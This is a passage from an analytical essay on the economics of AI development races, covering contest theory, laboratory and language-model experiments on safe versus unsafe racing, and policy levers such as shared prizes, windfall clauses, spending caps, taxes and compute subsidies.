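Players usually bid less as they gain experience, but they still bid more than the equilibrium at the end of most experiments. Telling them what everyone else bid reduces overbidding further if they play for long enough, such as 60 rounds. Players who have just won tend to bid more in the next round, which counteracts this learning.

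In theory, each contestant in a Tullock contest spends less as more people enter. In an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy with a prize of 1,000, people hardly adjusted their spending to the number of contestants.

| Players | Equilibrium bid | Average bid | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 2,934 |

Theory predicted that nine players would spend a total of 889, but they spent more than three times that. In Gneezy and Smorodinsky's auctions, total spending in the last round was also more than double the predicted level, but it was about the same for every group size, as theory predicts. New AI developers might therefore add more to total effort than the equilibrium formula implies, at least until the other developers learn to cut back.

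The theory predicts the effects of inequality between players more accurately. Sheremeta cites several experiments in which unequal players spent less in total than equal ones, so the discouragement effect also appears in the laboratory.

### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gave players a choice between speed and safety, which none of the experiments above did. People recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. It earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead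 at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level.

Only a company that wins or ties can then suffer a setback, in which it loses everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe.

Choosing Unsafe occasionally is very tempting in this game. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe expect 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, that company's risk is only 10 percent, and it expects about 99.

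The 340 people who finished chose Unsafe often at every risk level, and somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent. The planned comparison, between 60 and 90 percent, showed no detectable difference. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict what they chose.

The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being behind was estimated to make another Unsafe choice less likely.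 All of these findings came from exploratory analysis.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

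The models also responded differently to the risk of a setback. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of them. The last row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation of a population in which players copy more successful strategies.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
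| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average was 33 percent, which implies that it also rarely chose Unsafe at the middle risk of 60 percent. This pattern would earn the most if both companies had to make the same choice in every round. Always choosing Unsafe would earn each company about 61 at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

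Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, whereas nearly all the Claude models' games fell into two. Some of this difference comes from the design, because people faced a variety of opponents and each model faced only itself.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The study ran ten races per model at each risk level, so it is best read as a warning against using language models as stand-ins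 for people in simulated races, and it provides little evidence about how AI companies behave.

### Whether AI developers would overbid too

The prize in each of Gneezy and Smorodinsky's rounds was worth about $1.35. Someone may waste a dollar for the fun of winning, but a company that wastes billions has to answer to its board and investors. Deliberation seems to help even on a small scale, since pairs of students who chose their bid together bid 25 percent less than individuals. Companies can also hire people to calculate bids, which should reduce simple mistakes.

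Other differences point towards more overbidding. Players bid less when they earn their endowment than when the experimenter gives it to them, and executives mostly spend other people's money. Experience reduces overbidding, but the race to AGI may happen only once. The people who run AI companies chose to compete, so they may well enjoy winning more than the average student does, though none of these experiments tests that.

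The laboratory results therefore can't supply a percentage to add to forecasts of AI spending. They do suggest that contestants want more than money, and a wish to win for its own sake would make equilibrium forecasts of racing too low and could make the race more dangerous. In the earlier example of Polborn's model, two developers who each valued the prize at half the loss from a catastrophe could not sustain a risk below 29 percent. If joy of winning made the prize worth 72 percent more to them, the lowest sustainable risk would be about 38 percent. The lowest risk would be the same if only one of them felt that way, because the developer that most wants to win sets the limit for both.

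## One prize, several prizes or shared prizes

A government that wants developers to race less hard can make losing better instead of making winning worse, because the prize V that drives their effort is the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing.

### What the loser keeps

When two developers compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1, each spends a quarter of V, the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, each spends 25. If the loser instead gets 20 of the 100, V falls to 80 − 20 = 60 and each spends 15. Both are better off, because each still collects 50 on average but keeps 35 after spending instead of 25.

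The guarantee should also make them more careful. Each would still lose 50 on average in a shared catastrophe, but would now gain at most 60 by cutting corners to beat the rival.

If a government paid the loser 20 from its own funds and left the winner's prize at 100, V would be 80 and each developer would spend 20. The government would have to pay the loser 40 to bring each developer's spending down to 15.

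When there are three developers, they can also compete for second place. Suppose the same formula that determines the winner also determines the runner-up from the remaining two. Each developer then spends 2/9 of the first prize, plus 1/18 of the second, minus 5/18 of the third.

| First, second and third prizes | Each of two spends | Each of three spends |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 25 | 22.2 |
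| 80, 20, 0 | 15 | 18.9 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0 | 13.9 |
| 100, 20, 0 | 20 | 23.3 |
| 100, 20, 20 | | 17.8 |

Funding a second prize out of the first lowers effort in both cases. Adding a second prize on top of the first lowers effort with two developers but raises it slightly with three, unless every loser gets the same payment. Naudé and Dimitri's second prize, which teams also had to compete for, increased investment too. *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* found in the laboratory that a single prize drew the most effort, followed by unequal prizes and then equal ones, which matches the table's prediction for a fixed sum.

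### Why a shared market need not slow a race

Developers can race just as hard when they share the market as when one of them wins all of it. If they divide it in proportion to their spending, a developer that cares only about its average payoff has the same incentives as in a lottery for the whole market with odds proportional to spending. With two developers and a market worth 100, each spends 25 either way.

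Only the part of a developer's share that doesn't depend on effort slows the race. If customers' habits split half the market equally and effort decided the other half, each developer would spend 12.5. Developers would also spend less in a shared market than in an all-pay auction, where each would spend 50 on average, but the same is true of a lottery for the whole market.

### An experiment with shared prizes

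Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested this with 144 students at Purdue University. The students played 20 rounds of each of three contests. In each round, they faced a randomly chosen opponent for a prize of 100 francs ($2.50). In one contest, the better performer won the prize. In another, a lottery picked the winner, with chances proportional to performance. In the third, the players split the prize in proportion to performance.

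An effort of e cost e²/100 francs, so each extra unit cost more than the last. The computer multiplied each player's effort by a random number to get their performance. The number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions (low noise) and between 0 and 2 in the rest (high noise).

| | Low noise: predicted, actual effort | High noise: predicted, actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance wins | 70.7, 62.4 | 50.0, 51.2 |
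| Lottery | 34.6, 51.3 | 31.1, 46.1 |
| Shared prize | 34.6, 45.2 | 31.1, 42.4 |

Sharing the prize reduced effort by 12 percent compared with the lottery when noise was low and by 8 percent when it was high, although theory predicted no difference. Players who shared the prize still made much more effort than predicted. With low noise, average payoffs imply that players spent about 23 francs a round on a shared prize and 30 on a lottery, compared with a predicted 12 for both.

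A wish to win for its own sake may explain part of the difference. Almost 60 percent of the students made some effort in a final contest with no prize, and those who tried harder there had also tried harder in all three main contests. The link was strongest in the lottery. Cason and colleagues also suggest that players may favour efforts near the middle of the allowed range. That could explain some of the overspending in both formats, but not why sharing reduced it.

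Sharing the prize may also attract competitors. *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which proportional prizes drew more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize. Weaker players were less discouraged, and stronger players performed as well as they did for a single prize. A shared AI market might likewise keep trailing developers in the race without slowing the leaders.

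### When one prize produces the most effort

Economists usually ask how to divide a fixed sum among prizes to get the most effort, so someone who wants to slow a race would use their results to find divisions that reduce effort. The question goes back to 1902, when the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between first and second place. He suggested a ratio of three to one but did not state what the organiser was trying to achieve.

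In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2000) studied contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. The highest effort wins the first prize, the next highest wins the second, and so on. If each unit of effort is no harder than the last, a single prize produces the most effort on average. Increasing the first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the most able. A second prize encourages contestants of middling and low ability, but the most able ease off because coming second is no longer so bad.

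The result can change if unit costs rise with effort. The most able contestants then work at a level where each extra unit of effort costs more, so splitting the prize reduces their effort only a little, while the others can add effort at a lower unit cost. In one of the paper's examples, with three contestants and a cost that rises with the square of effort, the best division gives about 63 percent to first place and 37 percent to second. By the paper's formulas, this division produces about 4 percent more effort than a single prize. If unit costs were constant, it would produce 11 percent less.

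Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, found that when unit costs are constant, even slight uncertainty about rivals' abilities makes a single prize best for total effort. If all contestants are known to be equal, the way the prize money is divided makes no difference to total effort, provided that last place gets nothing.

### When more equal prizes raise effort

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that more unequal prizes always reduce average effort among equal contestants whose unit costs rise with effort.

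Equal contestants in an all-pay auction compete until none of them expects a profit. If three developers compete for prizes totaling 100, each bears an average cost of 33.3, however the total is divided. Unequal prizes make their efforts vary more, because they raise the return on very high effort and lower the return on moderate effort. When each additional unit of research costs more than the last, occasional bursts of effort make research more expensive, so the same average cost buys less of it.

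For example, suppose effort x costs x²/100. With a single prize of 100, each of three developers is equally likely to choose any effort from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. With two prizes of 50, no developer's effort exceeds 71, and the average rises to 55.5, but the average of the highest effort falls from 75 to 67. Splitting the prize would therefore do harm if every lab's research adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, but could help if only the most advanced system is dangerous.

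*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) found that a single prize produces the most effort when extreme luck is rare, and that sharing the prize does when extreme luck is common. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023), contestants choose how risky their projects are. A developer with rising unit costs can then work steadily and gamble on its research direction, so unequal prizes no longer lead to costly bursts of effort, and the division of the prizes does not affect effort.

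Even if unit costs in AI rise, as they probably do, it's unclear whether rewarding more of the top finishers would slow developers down or speed them up. Paying every loser is a safer choice, since it reduces what each developer can gain by trying harder.

### How a windfall clause changes safety

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which developers would promise to give a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. The clause's main aim was to spread the benefits, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that the promise could also make the race safer.

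The paper adds the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. In this example, a firm gets 100 from its own safe win, 50 from a rival's safe win (an enmity of 0.5) and nothing from a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Overtaking earns the runner-up 100(s − 0.2), and losing earns it 50s. Overtaking earns more when s is above 0.4, so the leader can't be any safer than that without being overtaken. At that safety level, the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

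Now suppose each firm pledges that, if it wins, it will donate a share of its profits to causes that both firms value at 80 percent as much as their own profits. The firm that is behind would benefit from the donations even if it lost, so it has less reason to cut safety to overtake the leader.

| Share pledged | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
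| None | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 28% | 65 | 47 |
| 65.2% | 0 | 87 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Both firms would rather pledge everything than have no clause. The leader would like to reduce a full pledge to 65.2 percent, the smallest pledge that removes the risk. According to the paper, leaders will want to renegotiate in this way but will rarely want to abandon the clause altogether.

### Which firms would sign

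Firms might also sign before they know who is ahead. The paper's main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. By its formulas, both firms gain from a full pledge if they value the donations at 58 percent or more of their own profits. With five firms, 33 percent is enough, because the race without a clause is more dangerous. Firms would then sign even if they would rather a rival kept its winnings than donated them to the chosen causes.

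In the earlier example, however, a firm with a large lead (0.5 or more) could be perfectly safe and still win without a clause, so signing one would only cost it money.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which reassures each firm that it won't be bound alone. But any competitor, including a foreign developer or a state project, could block the agreement by staying out.

### What undermines the clause

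The winner might refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a firm with extreme profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The paper argues in response that firms have a lot to gain from making their promises believable, but that incentive doesn't give them a way to make a promise binding.

A less obvious weakness is that the clause has no effect on safety in this model if firms care only about profits and not about the donations. The pledge shrinks the winner's reward, but the loser still gets nothing, so the runner-up is just as eager to overtake.

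Paying the losing firm would work better with firms that care only about their own profits. With the same lead of 0.2, two such firms would face an 80 percent risk of disaster. If the winner had to give 40 percent of its profits to the loser, the risk would fall to 40 percent. Such a payment is closer to Tan's prize-sharing, which guarantees a share to the state that deploys second, but it would do much less to spread the benefits to the public.

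The model also ignores luck, so safety in it responds very strongly to small changes in what firms want. A clause would probably affect safety less in a contest where luck matters.

### Prizes for passing a safety test

A government could also offer the winner an extra prize if its system passes a safety test. Suppose two equal developers compete for a market worth 100, and cutting corners while the rival is careful raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. Safe systems always pass the test, but unsafe ones sometimes pass too. The table shows how large the extra prize must be to keep both developers careful, leaving aside their own fear of a catastrophe.

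| Unsafe systems that pass | Extra prize needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 25% | 29 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 75% | 200 |
| 83% or more | No prize is large enough |

A test that wrongly fails safe systems also weakens the incentive. If it passes half of unsafe systems and fails a tenth of safe ones, the extra prize has to be 67 instead of 50.

Another drawback of an extra prize is that it makes winning more valuable. If developers can also choose how much to spend and r is 1, an extra prize of 20 raises each careful developer's spending from 25 to 30. A government that can keep untested systems off the market avoids this by making the existing prize of 100 depend on passing the test. This approach also works with a less accurate test. Even if half of unsafe systems passed, a developer that cut corners would have a 60 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of passing, for an expected prize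 of 30, compared with 50 for being careful.

The test has to catch more unsafe systems when cutting corners gives a developer a larger advantage. If a careless developer were certain to beat its careful rivals, the test could pass at most half of unsafe systems with two developers and a fifth with five. Repeated attempts make this harder, because a test that passes half of unsafe systems on each independent attempt will pass 87.5 percent of them within three. Developers might also learn to build systems that do well on the test without being safe, so the test could become less accurate once they start competing for the prize.

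### Whether power can be shared

The windfall model assumes that the prize can be split into parts of any size. The paper says the prize could be economic power as well as profit, but power over a rival is harder to divide than money. A fifth of the profits is worth a fifth as much as all of them, whereas a state with a fifth of its rival's military strength may still be defenceless. If the winner gave its rival enough strength to defend itself, the winner would no longer dominate, so that part of the prize would be lost rather than shared.

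In theory, states could share an indivisible prize by drawing lots. If a lottery unaffected by effort decided the winner 40 percent of the time, each of two states would spend 15 instead of 25, the same amount as if the loser were guaranteed 20. But a state that could dominate the world seems very unlikely to hand over that power because it lost a draw.

States may be able to reduce the prize without sharing the power, because they compete partly out of fear of losing. Suppose winning is worth 20 to each state and being dominated is worth −80. V, the difference, is then 100, and each spends 25. If both were sure that the winner would leave the loser alone, so that losing was worth only −20, V would be 40 and each would spend 10. A state that wanted AGI only for protection would give up nothing by offering that guarantee. The loser would still need a way to enforce the guarantee, such as Forethought's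 proposed switches for shutting down the data centres.

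## Spending caps, taxes and entry fees

Governments can also act on effort directly, by limiting it, taxing it or charging developers an entry fee. A limit on spending can make developers spend more in total, so it may not slow a race.

### A cap that raises total spending

Che and Gale showed this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), using an all-pay auction between two lobbyists. In the earlier example, developer A values the prize at 100 and developer B values it at 60. Without a cap, they spend a total of 48 on average. B stays out 40 percent of the time because A is willing to bid up to 60.

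If neither may spend more than 29, B can guarantee at least an even chance of winning by spending 29, because A can no longer outbid it. That chance is worth 30 to B, so B always spends the full 29. A does the same, and total spending rises to 58.

| Cap | Expected total effort | Expected highest effort | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 36 | 70% |
| 45 | 48 | 35.3 | 70% |
| 29 | 58 | 29 | 50% |
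| 20 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Any cap between 24 and 30 raises total effort, but every cap in the table lowers the highest effort. The cap of 29 therefore makes the race more dangerous if every lab's research adds to the risk, and less dangerous if the risk comes only from the most advanced system.

The cap also makes B more likely to win. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 10 percent with A's system and 40 percent with B's. The cap then raises the overall risk from 19 to 25 percent.

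A tighter cap can draw in new developers. A third developer, C, that values the prize at 54 stays out when there is no cap. With a cap of 17, C can spend 17 for a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth 18 to it. All three developers then each spend 17, for a total of 51, compared with the 48 that A and B spend without a cap.

Che and Gale note that real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress limited contributions. They don't treat this as proof that the limits raised spending, because a lot else changed in those years and donors had ways around the limits.

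### How general the result is

The perverse effect occurs only in contests where small advantages are decisive. Fang showed that it doesn't occur between two contestants in a lottery, which is a Tullock contest with r = 1. With the same values in a lottery, a cap of 20 cuts A's spending from 23.4 to 20 and raises B's only from 14.1 to 14.6, so the total falls from 37.5 to 34.6.

For a cap to raise spending, its level must also suit the particular contestants. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the average expected before the contestants' values are known. Suppose a government thinks B's value is equally likely to be 60 or 100. Without a cap, it should expect total spending of 48 if the value is 60 and 100 if the value is 100, an average of 74.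 With a cap of 29, it should expect 58 in either case.

*Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) studies contests with many players and many prizes. If unit costs don't rise with effort, a cap always lowers total bids in a large enough contest, because everyone faces nearly the same competition. This result gives little assurance that a cap would lower total bids in a race between a few unequal developers.

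When unit costs rise with effort, a cap can raise total effort even between equally matched developers. Suppose two developers both value the prize at 100, and effort x costs x²/100. Without a cap, their efforts average 66.7 each. With a cap of 70, each chooses 70, which costs 49 and gives an even chance of winning, worth 50. Total effort rises from an average of 133 to 140, while the expected highest effort falls from 80 to 70. The cap rules out the most expensive efforts, so about the same spending produces more research.

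### Caps that developers can get around

Kaplan and Wettstein objected in a 2006 comment that real caps are rarely rigid. Israel fined Ehud Barak's party $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws in the 1999 election, which he won. The University of Oregon followed strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a locker room. In both cases, the cap made extra effort more expensive but not impossible.

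Suppose developers can exceed the cap of 29, but each unit beyond it costs them twice as much. A can still outbid B by paying more, so B remains discouraged. Kaplan and Wettstein prove that both contestants' average outlays and chances of winning are then the same as without a cap. A and B still pay 48 between them, but some of the money goes on evasion or fines, so total effort falls to about 42 and the highest effort to about 30. This cap limits the leading project almost as well as the rigid one, without raising total effort to 58.

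In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) showed that a leaky cap can still raise total costs if it weakens the stronger contestant's advantage. This can happen when the cap covers only one kind of effort and the stronger contestant relies on it more. Suppose two developers both value the prize at 100, but A's cheap computing power lets it do a unit of research for 0.6, while B pays 1. A limit on compute forces A to use other methods, which cost it 0.8 a unit, but doesn't affect B. A's average effort stays at 50, B's rises from 30 to 40, and their total costs rise from 60 to 80. The expected highest effort also rises, from 60 to 63.

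The effect of a cap also depends on the penalty for exceeding it. In Che and Gale's model, a cap enforced by fines leaves total costs unchanged, while one enforced by a penalty such as prison raises them when one contestant has lower costs than the other. Pastine considered a politician who prefers one policy outcome to another. In that case, a cap enforced by fines always changes total costs, and tightening it can increase contributions. A government choosing an AI supplier might also have a favourite.

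### A tax on effort

A tax avoids most of these complications. Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and the government adds a 25 percent tax to whatever they spend on the race. Each unit of effort now costs 1.25, so each developer stops at

100 / (4 × 1.25) = 20

instead of 25. Each also pays 5 in tax, so its total outlay is still 25. Each still has an even chance of winning and still expects a payoff of 25.

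The tax therefore cuts research by a fifth, raises 10 for the government and costs the developers nothing on average. Each pays 5 in tax but saves 5 on research, because it can spend less without falling behind when its rival also spends less. Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, worked out when a tax on contestants can raise money without leaving them worse off, in lotteries and all-pay auctions.

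In the all-pay auction with values of 100 and 60, the same tax lowers total effort from 48 to 38.4 and the highest effort from 36 to 28.8. The tax restrains the leading project about as much as the cap of 29 does, but total effort is a third lower than under the cap.

A tax can also help indirectly, by funding the regulators who write and enforce the rules. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this kind of tax with corrective taxes, which make developers pay for the harm they do to others. A corrective tax works fully only if the government estimates that harm correctly. A tax that funds regulators doesn't depend on that estimate, though it does depend on the regulators being competent.

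### A tax on the prize

A 20 percent tax on the winner's prize has the same effect on effort. The prize falls from 100 to 80, so each developer again spends 20. The government collects 20 instead of 10, and each developer expects a profit of 20 instead of 25.

An ordinary tax on profits might not slow the race. If developers can deduct everything they spend on racing, and even losers get the full benefit of the deduction, the tax reduces the gains and costs of racing in the same proportion, so each developer still spends 25.

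Taxing the prize can also make developers more careful, which a tax on spending may not do. In the earlier example of Polborn's model, where developers compete by loosening restraints, two developers with π = 0.5 could not hold the risk of catastrophe below 29 percent. A 20 percent tax on the prize lowers π to 0.4 and reduces the lowest risk they can sustain to 25 percent. A tax on spending would have no effect in this model, because loosening restraints costs no money.

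This tax is owed only if things go well, so there would be something to collect, unlike with a penalty for causing a catastrophe. But the winner might be too powerful to be forced to pay, as with Naudé and Dimitri's tax on unfriendly AGI.

### Taxing the leader or the laggard

Taxing the leader most heavily can speed up the race. If a 40 percent tax cuts the value of A's prize from 100 to 60, A and B are evenly matched. In the all-pay auction, total effort then rises from 48 to 60 and the highest effort from 36 to 40, but in the Tullock contest with r = 1, total effort falls from 37.5 to 30.

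In *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction*, Mealem and Nitzan (2012) looked for the taxes that get the most effort out of two unequal contestants without costing the organiser money on average. In an all-pay auction, the best taxes make the prizes equal. Here that means taking 20 from A if it wins and adding 20 to B's prize if B wins, which raises total effort to 80. In a Tullock contest with r below 2, the best taxes narrow the gap between the prizes but don't close it.

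A government that wants less effort would do better to tax the weaker developer. If a tax cuts B's prize from 60 to 40, total effort falls to 28 in the all-pay auction and 28.6 in the lottery. The tax would be hard to defend politically because it protects the developer that is already ahead.

### Charging developers to compete

An entry fee reduces the number of developers but can lead those that remain to spend more. In the earlier example with r = 1, a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five developers entered and spent 16 each on research. A licence fee of 8 raises the cost of entry to 12, so only two enter. Total research spending falls from 80 to 50, but each developer now spends 25. If the danger depends on how far the best-funded project gets, the fee could increase it.

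The effect also depends on what the government does with the fees. Suppose it adds them to the winner's prize, perhaps as a contract for whoever succeeds. Three developers then enter, because the prize has grown to 124, and each spends 27.6. Total research spending is about 83, more than it was without the fee.

In an all-pay auction between two unequal developers, even a very small entry fee could end the race, because the weaker developer already expects zero profit and would expect a loss if it paid the fee.

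### When dearer compute makes AI safer

These examples leave out spending on safety, which uses some of the same resources as the race. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone bears a loss.

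The model measures safety by the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. Three numbers describe the technology:

- α is the percentage by which safety rises when a developer uses 1 percent more compute on safety.
- β is the percentage by which performance rises when it uses 1 percent more compute on performance.
- θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent.

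If a developer increases both kinds of compute by 1 percent, its safety changes by α − θβ percent. Dearer compute makes developers buy less of both, so with identical developers it makes AI safer only if θβ is larger than α, or

θ > α/β

The paper's introduction states this condition backwards, but the derivation is clear. In the equations, the result holds despite the split between the two uses because, at any given level of safety, the amount of money developers want to spend on each use doesn't depend on the price. Doubling the price therefore halves the quantity they want for each use.

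Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has an 80 percent chance of not causing a disaster. The table shows what happens when the developer halves both kinds of compute, before it adjusts its budget to the new level of safety.

| How much performance harms safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 77% |
| θ = 1 | 80% |
| θ = 2 | 85% |

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of extra resources depends on the technology, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it depended on the number of firms. The parameter θ describes the technology, and nobody knows its value for AGI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, but a chatbot's harmlessness is a poor guide to whether a developer could control AGI.

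They also checked their claims by solving many numerical cases, not by general proof, and their developers can't enter or leave the race.

### Whose compute to make cheaper

A cloud provider or a government could offer one developer a discount on compute. If the discount is large enough, the chance of disaster falls almost to zero, because rivals can't compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A smaller discount can make things worse by speeding up one developer without ending the race. Even a large discount doesn't bring the risk close to zero if developers value performance for its own sake, because the winner would keep trying to improve performance.

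*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* then considers a case where one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and either or both can receive a 50 percent discount. If performance harms safety fairly strongly, the discount should go to the more productive developer. That takes some pressure off the leader, whereas helping the laggard would bring the two closer together and encourage both to cut corners on safety. If performance harms safety very strongly, neither should get a discount.

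Helping the more careful developer does not always make the race safer. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If one developer believes safety is much easier to achieve than the other does, the discount should go to the one that thinks safety is hard. If their beliefs differ only a little, it can be safer to help the less worried one.

The result also changes when one developer is more cautious because it fears a disaster more. In many of the cases tested, the discount does more good when given to the developer that fears a disaster less. The more fearful developer will not give up as much safety to compete, so it needs less help.

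### Paying for safety itself

These discounts all apply to compute used for any purpose. A subsidy for safety work alone should be more dependable. If the price of safety compute halves, developers can buy twice as much for the same money. With α at 0.5, this raises an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster to 85 percent before they adjust their budgets, whatever θ is. This result follows from the model's equations, although Jensen and colleagues don't discuss it.

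A developer could claim the discount for safety and use the chips for performance, since the same chips can be used for both. Even honest researchers may disagree about which work counts as safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety. The government would then have to measure safety itself instead of spending on it, which raises the same problems as the safety tests discussed earlier.

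In a 2021 model by Han and colleagues, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduce risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could suppress useful innovation.

### Thresholds, allowances and export controls

Many proposals for regulating AI use compute thresholds. A developer may cross a threshold that triggers reporting or testing if it does the extra work, but the threshold can still act as a cap. Suppose two equal developers would each spend 25, and anyone spending more than 20 must bear a fixed compliance cost of 1. If both stop at 20, either could gain only about 0.6 by spending more, which is less than the compliance cost, so neither crosses the threshold. If the threshold were 10, the gain from crossing it would be 6.8, and a cost of 1 would not deter either developer.

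A low threshold therefore mostly produces information, and a modest compliance cost limits training only when the threshold is close to what developers would have chosen anyway. Even the modest cost in the example is 1 percent of the prize, or $10 billion for a prize of $1 trillion, which is probably far more than a set of reports and tests would cost.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting computing operations through tradable allowances, mainly to make AI more efficient and accessible. It proves that companies in its model use less compute under the scheme. A fixed total of allowances would also prevent the perverse effect of individual caps, because total use couldn't exceed the limit.

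Trading creates a different problem in a race, since a developer can win by buying its rival's allowances. Suppose two equal developers each hold allowances for 15 units of effort and compete for a prize of 100. If both use all their allowances, each has an expected payoff of 35. If A instead buys B's allowances for 40, B is better off, and A can win the prize with almost no further spending, for a payoff of about 60. The trade slows the race but leaves only one developer in it. To avoid this, a government would have to limit how many allowances each developer could hold.

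American limits on selling advanced chips to China resemble a tax on a rival's effort, though *AI Cap-and-Trade* notes that they were loosening in 2026. In the example with values of 100 and 60, raising B's unit cost by 25 percent lowers total effort from 48 to 35.5 in the all-pay auction and from 37.5 to 32.4 in the lottery. If the United States is ahead, such controls should slow the contest between the two countries, and loosening them should speed it up. The controls do nothing about the race among American developers, and neither does the White House Accord of September 2026, which contains no cap, tax or fee.

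### A tax that stops at the border

The tax on effort left developers' expected payoffs unchanged because it fell on all of them equally. If only A's country imposes it, A cuts its effort from 25 to 19.8, while the effort of its foreign rival, B, falls only slightly, from 25 to 24.7. A's chance of winning falls to 44 percent. A's expected payoff falls from 25 to 19.8, and B's rises to 30.9.

Total effort still falls, from 50 to 44.4, so the tax slows the race. But A would have good reason to oppose it or move abroad, though A would lose nothing if the tax also covered B. *AI Cap-and-Trade* acknowledges the related worry that a country could lose its lead in AI by imposing domestic limits.

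### What a regulator can see

A government can tax or limit only what it can measure. Data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms may be hard to detect from outside the lab. Suppose research depends equally on compute and researchers, and a developer can partly replace one with the other. A 25 percent tax on compute alone then cuts each developer's compute by 20 percent but its total effort by only 11 percent. A regulator who measured only compute would overestimate the tax's effect on effort by a factor of almost two.

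Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. How good those tools must be depends on how decisive the contest is. Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize of 100 under a spending cap of 20, and one considers secretly exceeding it. When the decisiveness parameter r is 1, it can gain at most about 0.6. In an all-pay auction, it can gain 49 by spending 21, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

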